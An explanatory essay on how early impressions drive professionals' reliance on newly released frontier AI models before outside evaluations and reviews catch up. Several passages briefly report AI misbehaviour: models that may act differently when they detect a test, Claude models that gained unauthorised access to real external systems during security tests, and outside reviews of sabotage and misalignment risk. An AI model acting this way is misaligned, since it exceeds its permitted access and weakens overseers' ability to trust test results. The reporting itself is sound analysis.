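# How early impressions of newly released AI models shape reliance before evaluations mature

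## What is known about a new model on release day, and how fast do professionals adopt it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them through chat applications, coding tools and a programming interface that lets other firms build the models into their own products. New versions arrive every few weeks, so programmers, lawyers, analysts and doctors who use them repeatedly have to decide whether to give real work to a model that hardly anyone outside its developer has used for long.

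Evidence about a model keeps arriving for months after its launch, but many adopters do not wait for it. They rely on the developer's announcement, what the first users write and a few days of their own experience. Sometimes that is enough, but nobody can tell on release day whether it will be, because most of the observations needed to judge that do not exist yet.

### The order in which evidence arrives

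The first evidence about a new model is the developer's own tests, usually published at launch in a system card, a document that covers the model's tests, risks and known failures. The developer has had the finished model longer than anyone else, and only the developer can freely test it with its safeguards off, compare it with half-trained versions or search the records of its use inside the company. The system card is therefore normally the best source on release day for known failures and dangerous abilities. But the developer is also selling the model, and it chooses the tasks, the rival models for comparison and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and files. A different harness can produce a different score, and the tasks do not include the adopter's own work.

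Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. "Evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also be more common than the company believes. This second limitation matters outside catastrophic risk too, because if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a poorer guide to how it will behave at work.

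Testers with early access, meaning the developer let them use the model before its public release, publish reports on launch day or within hours of it. They often try long, untidy jobs that no standard test includes. A good report can establish that the model is able to do a job, but not how often it would succeed, because completing a job once gives only one observation. Another limitation is that the developer picked the testers. Around the same time, thousands of ordinary users do their own vibe-testing, which means trying the model informally on their own prompts.

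Independent benchmark runs follow over days and weeks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so an outside party can test every model under the same conditions. However, the leading models now score very close together. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that tests their designers expected to stay hard for years last only months before models exhaust them. It also gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of *d* points implies an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The 22-point lead of first place over fourth implies about 53 wins in 100 comparisons. That difference is real over many thousands of votes, but a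 single user would struggle to notice it.

An average score is also a poor guide to reliability, which covers how consistently a model succeeds across repeated runs, varied tasks and changed conditions, and how severe its failures are. When two models with the same average fail, one may make a small mistake while the other deletes a database.

Outside safety reviews take even longer, and they address a different question from the adopter's. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities and risks in frontier models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from misaligned AI agents inside those companies, meaning models that carry out multi-step work with tools and pursue ends their developers did not intend. A law firm would learn nothing from a reassuring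 verdict about whether the model invents citations. Such a review has a more limited use for ordinary adopters, who can see from it how accurate a developer's account of its own tests appears after careful outside scrutiny.

Evidence from field studies and incidents comes last because it requires real users doing real work. It is the only evidence about the conditions adopters actually face, and early adopters produce it, so a policy of waiting for it works only if others adopt the model sooner. Safety reviewers also use this evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, counts weeks of public use without a major incident among its grounds for confidence.

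A lack of reported incidents in the weeks after a release can also mislead, because incidents may surface long after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6 and became public on 9 September.

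The incident happened before Anthropic's February risk report on that model and METR's March review, but neither could take it into account. It occurred in testing, without the safeguards that ship with released models, so it is weak evidence of how often customers run into problems. The timing is still sobering, because the evidence had been in the developer's own files for about seven months.

### Trust and reliance

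Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what they want it to do. Reliance is acting on a system's output or leaving work to it, whatever the person says about trusting it. Someone may distrust a model but still paste in its code because a deadline is close, or think highly of a model but never use it because their employer forbids it.

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. The remedy for both is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the specific task. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 contract summaries right but only 70 of 100 legal citations. A lawyer with calibrated trust would skim the summaries and look up every citation. A general opinion of the model would not lead the lawyer to treat the two tasks differently. On release day these accuracy rates are unknown, so adopters cannot fully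 calibrate their trust, and the most they can do is stay willing to revise their beliefs about the model.

Surveys of software developers show that use of AI tools can rise while stated trust in them falls. In the large annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) found that fewer people trusted the tools.

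The 2026 edition drew 30,903 responses and offered more finely graded answers on trust. Of the 14,304 people who answered that question, Stack Overflow (2026) found that they divided as follows:

| Answer on trust in AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
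| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Although hardly anyone would trust these systems with an important decision, 80% of respondents reported using AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily, and that about a third of daily AI users spend four hours or more with it.

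Programmers can use AI heavily without over-relying on it, provided they check its output and trust it only as far as it is reliable. They seem to use it where they could catch its mistakes. 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% to debug, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones customers depend on. A questionnaire cannot establish whether they do catch the mistakes, because someone who has stopped verifying might also tick "I trust it when I can easily verify the output".

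Stack Overflow presents the 87% with at least some trust as a huge increase from 31% a year earlier, but the 87% includes everyone who trusts AI for low-risk tasks only, so much of the rise probably comes from the wording of the answers. Our World in Data describes the respondents as "not a random sample", since frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. The survey also covers AI tools in general, so traffic is better evidence of how people behave in the first days after a particular model's release.

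### How fast the traffic moves

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from customers' software to models from many developers. It records this traffic, usually in tokens, which are fragments of text of roughly a word or less. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* draws on seven months of traffic, to April 2026, from more than 200,000 teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month after launch. Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly a quarter of the Opus family's tokens in April, and its share was rising at a similar rate. The older versions remained available throughout, so shutdowns did not force these teams to switch.

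Adoption of Claude Fable 5 was faster. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's established model. That is 18% of the two models' combined requests, not of all traffic through Vercel's gateway. The series stops at day four because a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access on 12 June, so these data can't show whether the early users would have stayed.

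A second launch that month helps distinguish trying a model from depending on it. On 16 June, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), through its programming interface. By the end of the month, its daily tokens on the gateway had grown about 50-fold, doubling about every two and a half days, and its number of customers had grown far faster. Vercel ranked it eleventh by tokens in the final week of June.

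When the number of customers grows faster than total token use, average use per customer falls. For example, if ten teams each send 1,000 tokens on launch day and 2,000 teams send 500,000 in total two weeks later, volume has risen 50-fold, but the average per team has fallen to 250 tokens. We would expect this if many newcomers were sending a few test prompts while a smaller group moved real work to the model. A 50-fold rise from such a small base mostly shows curiosity, although the average doesn't distinguish these groups, and some of the first customers may have become very dependent on the model within those two weeks.

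The same caution applies to first-day records. According to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns fixed choices and probabilities instead of prose, reached more than twice the share of teams in its first 24 hours that any other recent launch had. A team counts as having used the model after one request. But the venture investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that by the fifth month models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers, compared with around 90% for ordinary business software. His comparison is rough, and customers may leave because something better has appeared, not because the model disappointed them. In a guide for developers choosing models, Vercel treats retention weeks after release as a criterion separate from leaderboard scores.

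Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported on 12 November that models in Vercel's data had a "half-life" of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. The second figure is clearer than the first, which could refer to the time in which a model's traffic falls to half its peak or the time in which its share of all traffic does. The two measures differ in a growing market. Vercel's volume grew 29% in June alone, and at that pace a model that lost half its share over six weeks would lose less than a third of its actual traffic. The headline does not specify which measure applies, so the six weeks is best read as an indication of speed.

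Tokens are an imperfect measure of reliance because agents use so many of them, sending earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step. On OpenRouter, another gateway, the average request from an agent in October carried 86,200 tokens and the average request from a person about 3,500, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). One engineer who points a busy agent at a new model can use more tokens than hundreds of colleagues trying it by hand. Token volume also doesn't show how much is at stake. Back-office agents, whose errors can have legal or financial consequences, accounted for 5% of Vercel's June tokens and 14% of spending.

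### Whose traffic this is

Vercel's customers are mostly people who build software, and they have chosen a product sold on making it easy to switch models. Vercel describes moving between model developers at scale as "closer to a config change than to a vendor migration". Teams that send more than ten million requests a month regularly use 35 models on average, so adding a new release is routine for them. Vercel has an interest in showing that customers switch models often, but its counts come from its billing, and there is little reason to doubt them.

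A hospital may have to complete a security review, sign a contract covering patient data and get a clinical committee's approval before anyone can use a new model. A law firm may have access to a model only through research software whose vendor chooses the version. Large companies often buy access through a cloud provider or directly from a developer, so their use doesn't pass through Vercel. Vercel's data also miss people who select the new model in a chat application on the morning it launches, and who may well adopt it faster than any engineering team.

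Data from other gateways confirm that results depend on which customers are measured. Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 but, by Vercel's count, only 11% of its own in April 2026. Vercel counts more conservatively, but the gap is large enough that it probably also reflects different users. Databricks, a data-management company, publishes an index of traffic from thousands of enterprises. In early November 2026, its chart still listed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 Nano, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2025, separately alongside the newest releases. This is consistent with larger organisations keeping established models running while they adopt new ones, although a chart's legend is weak evidence.

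Vercel's figures probably describe the fast end of professional adoption, where nothing prevents professionals from adopting a new model. They are not evidence of how quickly medicine or law adopts new models.

### Outside review runs on a slower clock

Anthropic's August Risk Report, published on the 14th, covers the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. The outside review of that rating, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on 20 October. It agreed with the rating as METR's best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training.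 The reviewers judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The review endorsed the conclusion with qualifications but sharply criticized the argument for it, and it came 97 days after the date to which the claim applied. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

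A deeper review of the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took until 5 November. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

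Earlier reviews in 2026 varied in speed. METR (2026) took a month to publish its assessment of the report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came out in May, three months after the February report it covers, and states that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's review | Days from report to review |
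|---|---|---|
| 11 February: sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | 12 March | 29 |
| February: automated research | 8 May | at least 69 |
| 14 August: misalignment | 20 October | 67 |
| 14 August: automated research | 5 November | 83 |

These intervals and Vercel's figures measure different things, and most adopters were never waiting for METR. Independent benchmark results come much sooner. The comparison is still useful for the most thorough kind of evidence. If most traffic runs on models under two months old, and a review appears 97 days after its cut-off date, most of the traffic on publication day goes to models the review does not cover. Databricks's chart of 2 November is consistent with this. Its newest Anthropic entries were Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, while Fable 5, whose launch had drawn a rush in June, no longer had its own entry.

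Faster reviewing would not entirely remove the problem. Thirty of the 97 days had passed before Anthropic published its report, and the wider access that made the November review more informative also gave METR more material to work through. A late review can still help readers judge how much weight to give the developer's next set of claims, and that knowledge carries over to a new model better than a test score does.

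### Switching without deciding

Some people come to rely on a new model without choosing it themselves.

Customers can adopt new versions through an alias, a name that points to whichever version the developer currently prefers. When the developer points the alias to a new version, software that uses it switches without any action by the customer. Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026) reports that Netlify's gateway used the alias "jev-latest" by default, which pointed to version 1.13.0 in September 2026. A team that accepted the default had in effect agreed in advance to rely on later versions, such as 1.14 or 2.0, based on its experience with an earlier one. Customers can instead pin a version, which means naming an exact version and staying on it.

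Chat applications and coding tools also move users to new models through default settings. When a provider changes the default, everyone who has never opened the settings menu switches that day. They may carry over the trust they formed in the old model, and a new version number gives them little reason to revise it.

When a developer retires a model, customers who were content with it must find a replacement by the developer's deadline, regardless of how much evidence exists about the new model. Pinning a version works only as long as someone still serves it.

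Smaller changes can happen without a change in the model's name. When OpenAI sped up the fast mode of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, Vercel told customers that existing requests would get the new speed with no change to their code. Gateways also reroute failed requests, and about 3.5% of requests on Vercel's service succeed only after the first route has failed and the gateway has tried another. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns in its *State of AI Engineering* that a change of model can alter failure rates without any obvious change in the code. An engineer investigating such a fault would naturally check the code first and not find the cause there.

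Vercel counts the teams that use its gateway, but one team may run a product with a hundred thousand users. If its engineers switch the product to a new model on the third day after launch by editing one line of configuration, all of those users begin to rely on that model. Few of them will have read a system card or a launch-day review, and many will not know that the model has changed.

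## How do professionals judge a model in its first days?

Professionals who choose their own models usually start by trying a new one on their own work. By then, many have also heard someone else's opinion of it, often from a reviewer who had early access. Both kinds of judgement can be sound, but they depend on who tested the model and what they tried.

### What people do when they vibe-test

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied vibe-testing through a survey, a collection of public reviews and an experiment. The 51 survey respondents were volunteers from social media, and nearly all used AI tools daily. Most respondents (82%) had vibe-tested a model. Almost three quarters typically tried tasks from their own work, and about two thirds compared different models' outputs. When asked what mattered most in a response, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity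 and 41% fit with their own workflow.

Only 20% of respondents chose consistency, and only 39% typically ran the same prompt more than once, so most learn little about a model's reliability. About half improvise their tests and only 10% keep a consistent set, so most have no consistent basis for comparing this month's model with last month's.

Eighty-six percent of respondents had encountered a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. The question asked only whether this had ever happened, so the figure doesn't show how often it does. When asked how closely their impressions match published results, half chose 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale. These users seem to find benchmarks roughly right in general but sometimes badly off for a particular model.

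The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models, half of them YouTube reviews and the rest Reddit threads, blog posts and news articles. They used two AI models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, and checked the results by hand. They only accepted reports with a concrete test and a subjective judgement, so the collection is good evidence of the variety of vibe tests but doesn't show how common each kind is.

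Itzhak and colleagues draw a two-part definition from the survey and the collection. People adapt what they test, including the type of task, its difficulty and how much they leave unsaid. They also adapt how they judge the answer, for example by its clarity, tone or the effort it takes to read. Two lawyers could therefore give a model the same contract and disagree about the summary, because one wants half a page and the other wants every exception listed.

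### How a preference reverses

The experiment tested whether these two choices can change which model is judged better. The researchers took 100 short Python problems from a coding benchmark called MBPP+ and invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rewrote each problem as each user might phrase it. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the rewritten versions, the beginner mentions a statistics course and asks for a plain explanation before each block of code, while the advanced developer asks for the finished code and a very brief note.

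Pairs of models answered the original and rewritten problems, and AI judges picked the better answer from each user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically. One pairing set GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open-weight model from the same company. GPT-5.1 won this share of the comparisons:

| Version of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced |
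|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

In the top row, all four users had the same prompts and only the judging criteria changed, which moved GPT-5.1 from 3% for the beginner to 91% for the advanced developer. In the beginner's column, only the prompts changed, and GPT-5.1 rose from 3% to 77%. Neutral rewording made little difference, so the personal details in the prompts must account for most of that rise.

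The models' default styles probably explain this. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to be concise, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. A beginner would prefer GPT-OSS-20B until the prompt asked for explanations, which GPT-5.1 then gave too. The advanced developer's request for brevity would have helped GPT-OSS-20B in the same way. Someone who pastes a bare question into two models is therefore partly comparing default styles, which a sentence of instruction might change.

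Most of these comparisons were also between two correct answers. When the researchers counted these as ties, about 94% of comparisons on the original prompts were ties, and GPT-5.1's share of wins for the beginner rose only from 2% to 10% with personalisation. The reversal mostly reflects which of two working solutions a person would prefer.

The exact numbers are open to doubt because two of the three AI judges in this pairing were the models being compared. Counting only the third judge's votes, GPT-5.1 still won 72% of the beginner's personalised comparisons, but its share for the advanced developer fell to 40%. Six graduate students checked a sample of judgements on other pairs of models. On the original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the AI judges 89% of the time, but on personalised prompts they agreed with one another only 40% of the time. That sample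 had just eight items, and the students found the long answers exhausting to compare, so the disagreement may be noise, but the bottom row of the table still lacks human confirmation.

The effect also varied by which models were compared, and personalisation barely changed the result between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Every task was a single coding request with a single reply, and the judging left out stability and safety, which matter a lot in the long exchanges of a professional's first week with a model. I expect the basic finding to hold outside coding, though the study can't establish this.

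### Reviewers with an audience

Some professionals test new models informally and publish their verdicts, which reach thousands of people on launch day. Every is a company of roughly 30 people that publishes writing about AI and sells its own AI-based software, according to Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*. For its "Vibe Check" series, staff use a new model in their normal work and run it through the company's own tests. Each tester then rates the model, from "paradigm shift" down to "trash release", based on how readily they would use it again.

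Testers at Every spent about a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. One asked the model to rebuild the company's document editor from a single prompt, as he had asked its predecessor to do. Another ran 12 consulting tasks, and a third had it edit 20 old drafts and compared its changes with the editor in chief's. The review is enthusiastic but also gives readers useful information about the model's faults. The model broke explicit limits on length, and in one task five of 27 checkable quotations were not in the source.

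The testers began relying on the model before the trial ended. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, moved all his coding tasks to it, and his coding tool was soon making about five times as many requests to the model each day. A colleague was starting every new project on it. Their ratings reflect this existing reliance as well as their opinion of the model's quality.

A longer trial can produce different findings. Parrott (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Our Favorite Model to Collaborate With*, drew on about a month of use by nine staff members. Sol, an OpenAI model, came last of six on Every's writing test, yet the team strongly preferred it to two Claude models for daily writing. The test required a finished piece with little guidance, whereas in daily use the writers gave Sol plenty of context and corrected it as they went. The head of operations had found her early testing "truly magical",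 but late in the month she caught a serious calculation error in an analysis of usage data and wrote of having to rebuild trust. A review after one week might well have been published before she found the error.

Every aims to publish its model reviews on release day. When its review of OpenAI's o3-pro appeared about two weeks late, it apologised for breaking its "day-zero promise". Its reviewers don't always get to try a model before release, and *Checking In on GPT-5.1* reported on the model after a few days of use.

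Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, treats choosing a model like hiring. *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an article in his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes the standard prompts he gives new models. For example, he asks image generators for an otter on a plane and models that write code for a starship's control panel. These prompts take minutes and give him a feel for a model's habits. In a more careful test, he asked each model ten times to rate, from 1 to 10, the idea of a company that delivers guacamole by drone. Mollick would have given it 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models gave it much higher ratings than others.

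Repetition makes this useful because a single 8 out of 10 could be chance, but ten high ratings for a bad idea indicate a tendency that would affect any business advice the model gives. Mollick thinks that informal impressions are enough for individuals' daily work, but that organisations deploying a model at scale need systematic tests on their own tasks.

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the web framework Django, had no early access to Claude Fable 5. He published *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026) on launch day, after about five and a half hours of use. He asked the model to let his own software pause and request a user's approval, and it went on to fix four related issues in a library he maintains. He released the result that day as an alpha version of the library, written almost entirely by Fable, and judged it to be several days' worth of work. Willison knows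 this code better than anyone, so he was unusually well placed to spot bad work, and mistakes in an alpha release are fairly low-risk.

Willison also asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in code. He calls this benchmark "deeply unscientific", and readers have long wondered whether developers train their models for it. In July 2026 Dylan Castillo tested seven models on 48 combinations of animal and vehicle, three times each, and found no evidence of such training. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) ran the prompt on GPT-6 Astra the afternoon he got access and compared the results with those of three older models. A fixed prompt is useful for comparing drawings across models, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a model can do a task such as reconciling a set of accounts. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that trick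 questions and artistic prompts give only a limited signal, and that the only reliable method is to use a model for actual work, which takes months.

### How early access works

Developers give early access to at least two groups, reviewers and business customers. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how customers tested Claude Opus 4.6. A small group received the model days before its release, including Harvey, which makes legal software, the retail platform Shopify, and the app-building services Lovable and bolt.new. They ran their own benchmarks, tried their hardest problems and decided whether to offer the model to their users on launch day. Harvey also brought in experienced lawyers to test it.

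Anthropic doesn't explain how it picks these companies. The four it features are all heavy users with technical staff, and three sell products that depend on the quality of the models they're built on. They can find faults quickly, but they aren't typical of the customers who start using a model a week later.

The developer gets fault reports while it can still change the model, partners whose products support the model on release day, and publicity. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra quotes an early tester on the model's improvement in complex legal work. Anthropic's article quotes a vice-president of marketing at bolt.new, who praises Opus 4.6 for diagnosing bugs that earlier models had failed to fix. He may be right, but the developer decides which quotations to print. The testers get a head start on competitors and some influence over the product.

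Early access usually comes with an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time, which is why detailed reviews appear within minutes of an announcement. The terms are rarely public. In its reviews of Fable 5.1 and Sol, Every disclosed that the developer provided access and had no input on the review, but didn't state the conditions of access. Access can also end without warning. For example, Every lost access to Sol at the end of June 2026 while the model went through a government review, and got it back for the launch in July.

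Early testers may not have the final product. Anthropic's customers work with pre-production versions, and their feedback influences which version the company releases. Every's testers chose most of their ratings for Fable 5.1 before they knew its price, although one withheld the top rating partly because the price was unknown.

### Does access bias the reviews?

One reason to suspect bias is that a publication promising launch-day reviews needs developers to keep sending it models, and harsh reviews might put that at risk. Every also builds its products on those models. Shipper told Platformer that he has friends at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies ask what his team thinks before anything is published, in conversations that occasionally become heated. So a developer can have a chance to argue with the reviewer before publication even if it has no input on the text. Every's *o3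 Is Here* (2025) admits that the reviewer is rooting for an early model and that "it's awkward" when the model isn't good.

Every has still published critical reviews. It called Anthropic's Sonnet 5 a model that "impresses no one". Soon afterwards it reviewed Claude Opus 5, which its editor in chief, Kate Lee, summed up as "brilliant in flashes and frustrating in practice". Anthropic then gave Every early access to Fable 5.1 anyway. More recently, Every was lukewarm about GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. This is decent evidence against the cruder version of the argument, in which one bad review ends the relationship. But reviewers may still soften their wording, and less influential publications may fare worse.

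Reviewers also have a commercial reason to be honest. Every's readers pay $20 a month for a bundle that includes its reviews, and Shipper thinks better models won't take away Every's position as an arbiter between developers. That position would be worth little if readers found the models consistently worse than the reviews described.

Comparing reviewers with and without early access on the same launch is a rough way to check whether early access explains their enthusiasm. Every's *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World* followed about a week of testing before release. Willison started on launch day and was about as impressed, and both found the model slow and expensive. Early access therefore doesn't seem necessary to explain Every's enthusiasm, though this is only one launch, and Willison is also an enthusiastic user of these tools.

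I find the selection of reviewers more worrying than their wish for continued access, because it can distort a verdict even when everyone is honest. In Every's review of Fable 5, highly skilled AI users found the model transformative for their hardest tasks, while less experienced colleagues struggled to find a use for it. Suppose such a model delights 90% of expert users and 20% of everyone else. It would then delight 76% of a panel made up of 80% experts, but only 27% of an office made up of 10% experts. Every was right to report the difference between its testers, which a single headline rating would have hidden.

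Readers can allow for some of this. A reviewer's wish to please the developer would hardly lead them to report a specific fault, such as an invented quotation, and other users can check for it. The overall rating deserves less trust because it depends most on the reviewer's skills, tastes and relationships. Even so, a review based on a week of real work by named people who disclose their access is more informative than most other evidence available on release day.

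### Borrowed trust

Most people in an organisation will never carefully test each new model. One colleague tries it and recommends it in a meeting or group chat, and others start using it. Relying on such a recommendation is often sensible, because a colleague who works on the same files and checks the results may be a better guide to how the model will perform on them than any public benchmark.

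A recommendation is easier to pass on than the reasons for it. "It's great for coding" leaves out which code, how many attempts, which settings and how carefully the person checked. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that such advice could badly mislead someone with less experience. On the original prompts, an advanced developer who recommended GPT-5.1 over GPT-OSS-20B would have preferred it in 91% of cases, but a beginner who took the advice and used the same prompts would have preferred GPT-OSS-20B almost every time.

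Published endorsements have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Silas Alberti, head of research at the coding company Cognition, considers Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. Alberti has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, Cognition's AI software engineer. A reader who leaves Fable 5 running overnight in another harness is relying on his conclusion without his experience or the software he used.

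Borrowed trust also makes a group's agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Five colleagues who form their opinions separately provide close to five independent observations, but they provide fewer if they all read the same excited message first. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent opinions as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of people and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. For five people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7.

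At bolt.new, testers of Opus 4.6 deliberately held back their first impressions to avoid biasing one another. Other teams could easily copy this, but the company did not measure whether it changed anyone's verdict. The vibe-testing survey covered how people test models, but not whose opinion they had heard first. There is little direct evidence on how far a colleague's recommendation changes reliance on a new frontier model, and the correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. In a real team it could be much lower, or close to 1 if the boss is the first to try the model.

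## Do first impressions of an AI system last?

A first impression of a model, whether from a colleague or an afternoon of testing, matters more the longer it persists despite later experience. Experiments with simpler AI systems show that early errors can have a lasting effect, mainly on people who know enough to notice them. The largest recent experiment found hardly any such effect.

### Trust before use and trust from use

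In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or its circumstances too unpredictable, for people to understand it fully. This describes frontier models well. Users can't tell from a model's internals whether its next answer will be right, so unless they check every answer, they have to act on a general belief about the model.

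*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) summarises Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which divides trust into three parts. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, situational trust depends on circumstances such as the person's expertise, and learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. Learned trust has an initial part, which people hold before they use the system, and a dynamic part, which changes as they use it.

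Initial learned trust in a new AI model comes from launch reviews, the developer's reputation and experience with earlier versions, so it may have little to do with the model itself. Nourani, Hashky and Ragan point out in *User Profiling in Human-AI Design* that people form beliefs about AI from anecdotes and media stories that may be inaccurate.

People's general disposition seems to matter less. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant effect of propensity to trust, and only small effects of age and of how much people like engaging with technology. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which propensity to trust also did not predict reliance on AI.

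Dynamic trust should eventually correct a mistaken starting point, unless the first few results affect how people interpret later ones. Researchers test for this by showing everyone the same outputs in different orders. Someone who weighed all the evidence equally would end with the same opinion whatever the order.

### Errors first or errors last

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) recruited 116 people for such a test and analysed data from 111. About half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, the study of insects. The others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

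All participants reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a highlighted region that supposedly explained the label. An entomologist on the team simulated the classifier by writing the labels and marking the regions. Of the 40 labels, 19 were correct and 21 were wrong, for an accuracy of 47.5%. One group saw all the correct labels first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

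The order made a large difference to the experts' ratings but no significant difference to the novices'. Experts who saw the errors first reported lower average trust than each of the other three groups (p < 0.001 in each comparison). The interaction between expertise and order accounts for about a fifth of the variation in average trust that remains after allowing for their separate effects (partial eta squared of about 0.20, calculated from F(1, 107) = 26.14).

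Experts who saw correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change in their comments. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only eight said their trust had risen, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Five said it had fallen, and 11 expressed strong distrust throughout. One expert noticed the improvement but could not forgive the early mistakes, because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

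The average ratings overstate the bias, however. Suppose an expert simply kept count and set their trust at the percentage of labels that had been right so far:

| Photographs seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 76 | 63 | 54 | 47.5 |
| Wrong labels first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 30 | 40 | 47.5 |

This expert has no bias, yet the eight ratings average 80 in the top row and 17 in the bottom row. We should therefore expect a gap in average trust from careful people too.

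The change in trust over time is better evidence. When the errors came last, the counting expert's trust would fall by 52.5 points, and the real experts' trust also fell clearly. When the errors came first, the counting expert's trust would rise by 47.5 points, but the real experts' trust rose only slightly. Afterwards, experts who had seen correct labels first estimated the system's accuracy as significantly higher than those who had seen errors first, although both groups had seen the same 40 labels. The order made no significant difference on a longer trust questionnaire at the end (p = 0.055). First impressions therefore probably had a lasting effect, but a smaller one than the averages suggest.

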